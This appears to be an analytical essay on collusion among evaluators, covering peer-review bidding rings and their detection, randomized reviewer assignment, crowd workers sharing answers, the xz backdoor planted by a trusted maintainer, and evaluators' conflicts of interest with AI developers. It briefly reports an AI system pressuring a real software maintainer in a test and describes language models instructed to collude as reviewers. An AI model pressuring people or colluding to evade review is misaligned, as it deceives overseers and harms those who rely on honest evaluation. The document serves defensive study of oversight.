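*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests whether rings of reviewers who bid on each other's papers can be found from bidding records. It uses two sets of bids. One came from a real 2021 conference with 596 reviewers and 526 papers, though the researchers had to reconstruct who wrote what. The other was partly artificial, with 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers. The researchers added rings of different sizes, varied how many of each other's papers the members bid on, and ran several algorithms that look for unusually dense groups, including two designed to detect fraud.

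The algorithms did badly even when the collusion was blatant. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group picked out by the best algorithm overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If the algorithm named ten people, that would mean about five colluders and five innocent reviewers, which is too inaccurate for any conference to punish people on that basis.

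Rings that no algorithm detected could still get their members assigned to up to 30% of each other's papers in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The algorithms used only bids and authorship, so they couldn't check whether a bid made sense given the reviewer's expertise. Adding information about expertise would expose a reviewer who bids on a friend's paper in an unrelated field, but not a ring whose members all work on the same subject.

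In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated rings of this second kind. They built a conference from the profiles of 140 real researchers and 100 artificial papers, with a language model playing every reviewer. Colluders formed rings of two or three, and each targeted a partner's paper only if that paper was among the 20 closest to their own expertise. They then ran the same conference with everyone behaving honestly.

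When everyone was honest, 28% to 30% of the targeted papers went to at least one of the people who would otherwise have colluded, because they were suitable reviewers. The share rose to 72% when a fifth of the authors colluded and 77% when half did. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did on a ten-point scale. Each paper had three reviewers, so its average rose by just under a point.

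The size of these effects depends on how the simulated conference assigned papers. The strongest bid added 4 to a reviewer's assignment score for a paper, while expertise could add at most 1, so colluders could get most of the papers they wanted by bidding for them. A conference that gives bids less weight would probably see a smaller effect. The reviewers were also language models instructed to collude, and real people may be more nervous or less obedient.

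The detection algorithms either accused too many people or missed most of the colluders. In the run with 18 colluders, one algorithm found 16 of them but flagged 89 people in total, so more than four in five accusations were wrong. Another, which used only the strongest bids, flagged about four people, three of them colluders, and missed the other 15.

### Why context and collusion look alike

The people best placed to judge a paper work on the same problem, read the same literature and want to see what the others have found, so they have honest reasons to bid on each other's papers. A collusion ring that sticks to papers its members understand produces much the same pattern of bids.

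A mutual bid is therefore stronger evidence of collusion when such bids are rarer among honest people. Suppose 5% of pairs of authors are colluding, and all of these bid on each other's papers. In a broad field where only 1% of honest pairs also do so, 84% of the pairs with mutual bids are colluding. In a narrow speciality where 40% of honest pairs do so, the figure is 12%, and an organiser who punished every pair with mutual bids would mostly punish innocent people.

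Collusion is also hard to distinguish from shared expertise in code review. Two maintainers who approve each other's AI-written changes every week may have made a deal, or they may be the only people who know that part of the code. In one open-source project, reviews between frequent partners were slightly less useful, but the difference was far too small to help identify collusion.

The content of colluders' reviews may reveal more than whom they review. AAAI's audits, for example, look for scores that the review doesn't support. An overseer can also give a second evaluator the same work and compare the verdicts, or plant a serious fault and see whether a suspected partner reports it. Honest reviewers disagree too, so one generous review proves little, but 20 generous reviews of one colleague and none of anyone else are harder to explain.

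### Deals between strangers

Reviewers can now form collusion rings with strangers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts on social platforms in which people offer to bid on a stranger's paper and give it a high score in exchange for the same treatment of their own. Strangers have no shared employer or joint publications, so conflict-of-interest checks don't stop them from reviewing each other's papers.

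A deal to trade good reviews should collapse if the two reviewers will never interact again. Suppose Ana and Ben make one. Once Ana has Ben's paper, a dishonest review takes effort and could get her punished, but it doesn't help her own paper, which depends on Ben's review. She does better by reviewing honestly whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. If both foresee this, neither has a reason to make the deal. Xing and Brian show that this holds no matter how valuable a publication is.

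They argue that the deals survive because deadlines come round every few months and the online groups remember who kept their word. Let b be the benefit of a dishonest review, s the expected penalty for writing one, e the effort of making it convincing, t the cost of using up a bid, and ρ the chance that a bid secures the partner's paper. A colluder will keep cooperating only if

δ ≥ (s + e)/b + t/(ρb),

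where δ is how much the next round is worth to them compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership lasts that long.

For example, if the benefit is 100, the expected penalty 10, the effort 40 and the cost of a bid 5, and a bid succeeds half the time, δ must be at least 0.6. If an AI tool writes the review and cuts the effort to 8, δ need only be 0.28, so partnerships that are much less durable become worthwhile. Across 20,000 simulated reviewers, the same fall in effort raised the share who could sustain collusion from 68% to 92%. Reviewers can also cut their effort to almost nothing without AI if authors write the reviews of their own papers and send them to a partner to submit.

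Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Belonging to a colluding pair raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most sophisticated strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the papers that gained and lost places were all close to the borderline. ICLR's normal-looking acceptance pattern therefore can't rule out collusion.

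No detection method in the simulation scored above 0.322 on F1, where 1 is perfect. Each used a single kind of evidence, such as unusual bids or short cycles. Some tricks that hid colluders from one method made them easier to detect with another, so combining methods might work better.

These numbers come from a model that nobody has tested on a real conference, since conferences don't publish their bids. The model also assumes that colluders know when a partner has let them down, because authors can read their reviews. But reviewers are anonymous, so Ben could write an honest review and tell Ana that somebody else wrote it. Partnerships between strangers may be more fragile than the model suggests, unless reviewers' names leak.

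### Leaving part of the assignment to chance

An overseer that can't recognise colluders can still make it uncertain whether they will get the work they want. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to do this that has been available in OpenReview since 2021. Each reviewer has an expertise score for each paper. The software sets the probability of each reviewer getting each paper so that the expected total score of the assignments is as high as possible, with no probability above a chosen cap. It then draws a random assignment that matches these probabilities and keeps within everyone's workload limit.

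In this example, each of three papers needs one reviewer, and each reviewer takes one paper.

| Expertise score | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Without a cap, Ana gets paper 1, Ben paper 2 and Cal paper 3, for a total of 2.6. With a cap of q = 0.5, the software can do no better than toss a coin between that assignment and one that gives Ana paper 2, Ben paper 3 and Cal paper 1, for a total of 1.9. The expected total is 2.25, which is 13% lower. If Ana has promised to help the author of paper 1, the cap cuts her chance of getting it from certainty to one half, and no bid can raise it further. The cap equally limits someone who wants a rival's paper in order to reject it.

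Random assignment lowers the total score only a little when several reviewers know the material, but much more when only one does. If each reviewer scores 0.9 on one paper and 0.1 on the others, the total falls from 2.7 to 1.5, a loss of 44%.

Large conferences are in the first situation. On data from ICLR 2018, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total with q = 0.5. They could also prevent any two reviewers from the same group of 15 from judging the same paper without reducing the total further. But they formed the groups at random. Colleagues at a real institution often share a speciality, so keeping them off the same paper would probably reduce the total more.

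The loss has been smaller still in practice. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied a privacy workshop with 35 reviewers and 95 papers, where q was 0.5, and a stage of AAAI 2022 with 3,145 reviewers and 8,450 papers, where q was 0.52. Because some assignments were random, they could estimate that reviewers' own ratings of their expertise would have been only marginally higher without the cap.

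The workshop result is encouraging for small communities because 35 people who all know one subject can apparently replace each other. But people may not notice what they don't know, so their ratings are a weak guide to how many errors they caught.

Saveski and colleagues also found that relying more on the similarity between papers and less on bids would have given papers more expert reviewers. Relying less on bids would weaken the colluders' main tool too, but they could still try to manipulate the similarity score, for instance by removing papers on other subjects from their public list of publications.

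More recent methods try to improve the trade-off between randomness and match quality. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) adds more randomness with little loss of match quality, and *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) combines randomness with a penalty on pairs who bid on each other's papers.

In the simulation by Xing and Brian, random assignment worked far better than banning pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. Colluders who used the most sophisticated strategy got the paper they wanted 67.3% of the time. The ban reduced this only to 66.5%, partly because it does nothing when just one partner gets the other's paper. Random assignment reduced it to 31.1% and kept 96.8% of the honest reviewers' expertise.

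Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. At a success rate of 67.3%, a loyal partner who always bids will fail to get the paper three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so three failures are a good reason to suspect the partner. At 31.1%, a loyal partner will fail three times in a row 33% of the time. If Ana drops partners after three failures, she will lose many loyal ones, and if she waits much longer, Ben can take her favours for years without returning them. Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap, so that colluders know they can't rely on each other.

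Both effects are weaker against cash bribes, because an author can wait to see who has the paper and pay only then. In open-source projects, colluders can also see who approved what, so they can easily check whether a partner has kept a promise. Choosing reviewers at random would still deny colluders some of the approvals they want, if the project has several people to choose from.

### Crowd workers who help each other

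Evaluators can also share answers without meaning to deceive anyone. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues studied four platforms for online piecework, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, through 118 interviews in India, 1,364 surveys and a simple task in which workers marked their location on a map. Of the 4,856 responses to the map task, 41% came from people who had heard of it on an online forum and 36% from people who had found it by searching the site, although customers often assume that these workers are independent.

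Some also helped each other with the work itself. One husband and wife gave each task to whoever was better at that kind, and another woman asked her sons to help classify search terms. About 10% of the workers surveyed said that when they didn't understand the instructions, they asked on a forum or asked a friend or relative who did similar work.

Much of this probably improves the answers, but it causes trouble when a customer treats agreement as confirmation. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of them share an answer, those two always form the majority, and it is right only 80% of the time, the same as if the customer had paid for one worker.

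Sharing could also spoil tests of carefulness, since one forum post can reveal the answer to a known-answer question to everyone. It can defeat peer-prediction payments in the same way. Gray and colleagues suggest that platforms separate tasks that need independent answers from those on which workers may collaborate. That seems more realistic than a general ban, because workers turn to each other for help that the platforms don't provide. An overseer could similarly collect each insider's verdict before letting them discuss it.

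### When the trusted insider is the attacker

Tirole's model assumes that the supervisor and the agent are different people, but in the xz case they were the same. The compression software xz is part of most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer maintained it almost alone. A newcomer using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door that could have let the attacker into many computers.

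Jia Tan would have passed nearly every test of a good insider. They knew the code, had a long record of sound contributions, and were trusted by the person who knew the code best. Lamb's habit of giving priority to established contributors is a sensible way to save time, but it would not have stopped someone prepared to wait two years. Building such a record may also be getting easier, because an AI agent can make useful small changes over a long period for many accounts at once.

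The pressure on the volunteer can also come from an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an AI system in one of its tests had pressured the maintainer of a real software project.

A programmer from outside the project discovered the back door in xz when he investigated why logging in to his computer had become slightly slower. He caught it before most systems had installed the affected versions. Knowing how his own machine normally behaved was enough to see that something was wrong, and he didn't need to know xz well. For software this important, it makes sense to require a second approval from somebody who owes their position to neither the author nor the first reviewer. This could be a user or a maintainer of another project that depends on the software. They would know less about the code, but an attacker would find it much harder to arrange both approvals.

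### Evaluators who depend on the developer

AI companies rarely need to bribe evaluators, because they control things that evaluators want. A free subscription, like the one OpenAI gives the physicist Andreas Karch, is a small favour. Access to an unreleased model can be worth much more, because a researcher can't study the model without it. If the company can withdraw that access at any time, the researcher has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if nobody has mentioned the possibility.

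The hope of a job can sway an evaluator in the same way. Suppose an evaluator earns $10,000 for a report, and a favourable verdict would raise their chance of getting a job worth an extra $500,000 by five percentage points. The favourable verdict is then worth an expected $25,000 to them, more than the fee. Requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed would weaken this incentive, but it would also deter some of the most knowledgeable people from becoming evaluators.

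An evaluator who already works for the company and reports a serious fault just before a release may delay colleagues' bonuses and disappoint the manager who decides on promotions. In Tirole's terms, L is then negative, meaning the employee does better by keeping quiet, so the company gets a false report without paying for it.

A favourable verdict that brings a release forward by a month could also be worth many millions of dollars to the company, and no realistic fee or fine for one evaluator will outweigh that. It is safer to ensure that no single evaluator can approve the release. If two of three must agree, the company has to win over two of them. If each has a 20% chance of reporting an improper offer, approaching two carries a 36% risk of discovery.

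Some remedies are easy to write into a contract. The company can guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator concludes, and give up the right to block publication. An independent body can choose and pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

Excluding everyone with ties to the developer would waste a lot of knowledge. OpenAI's own staff sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update even though the user trial had gone well. An overseer can instead weigh what insiders say against their interests. Employees' criticism of their company's model deserves attention because they have something to lose by making it, but someone without a stake should check their approval.
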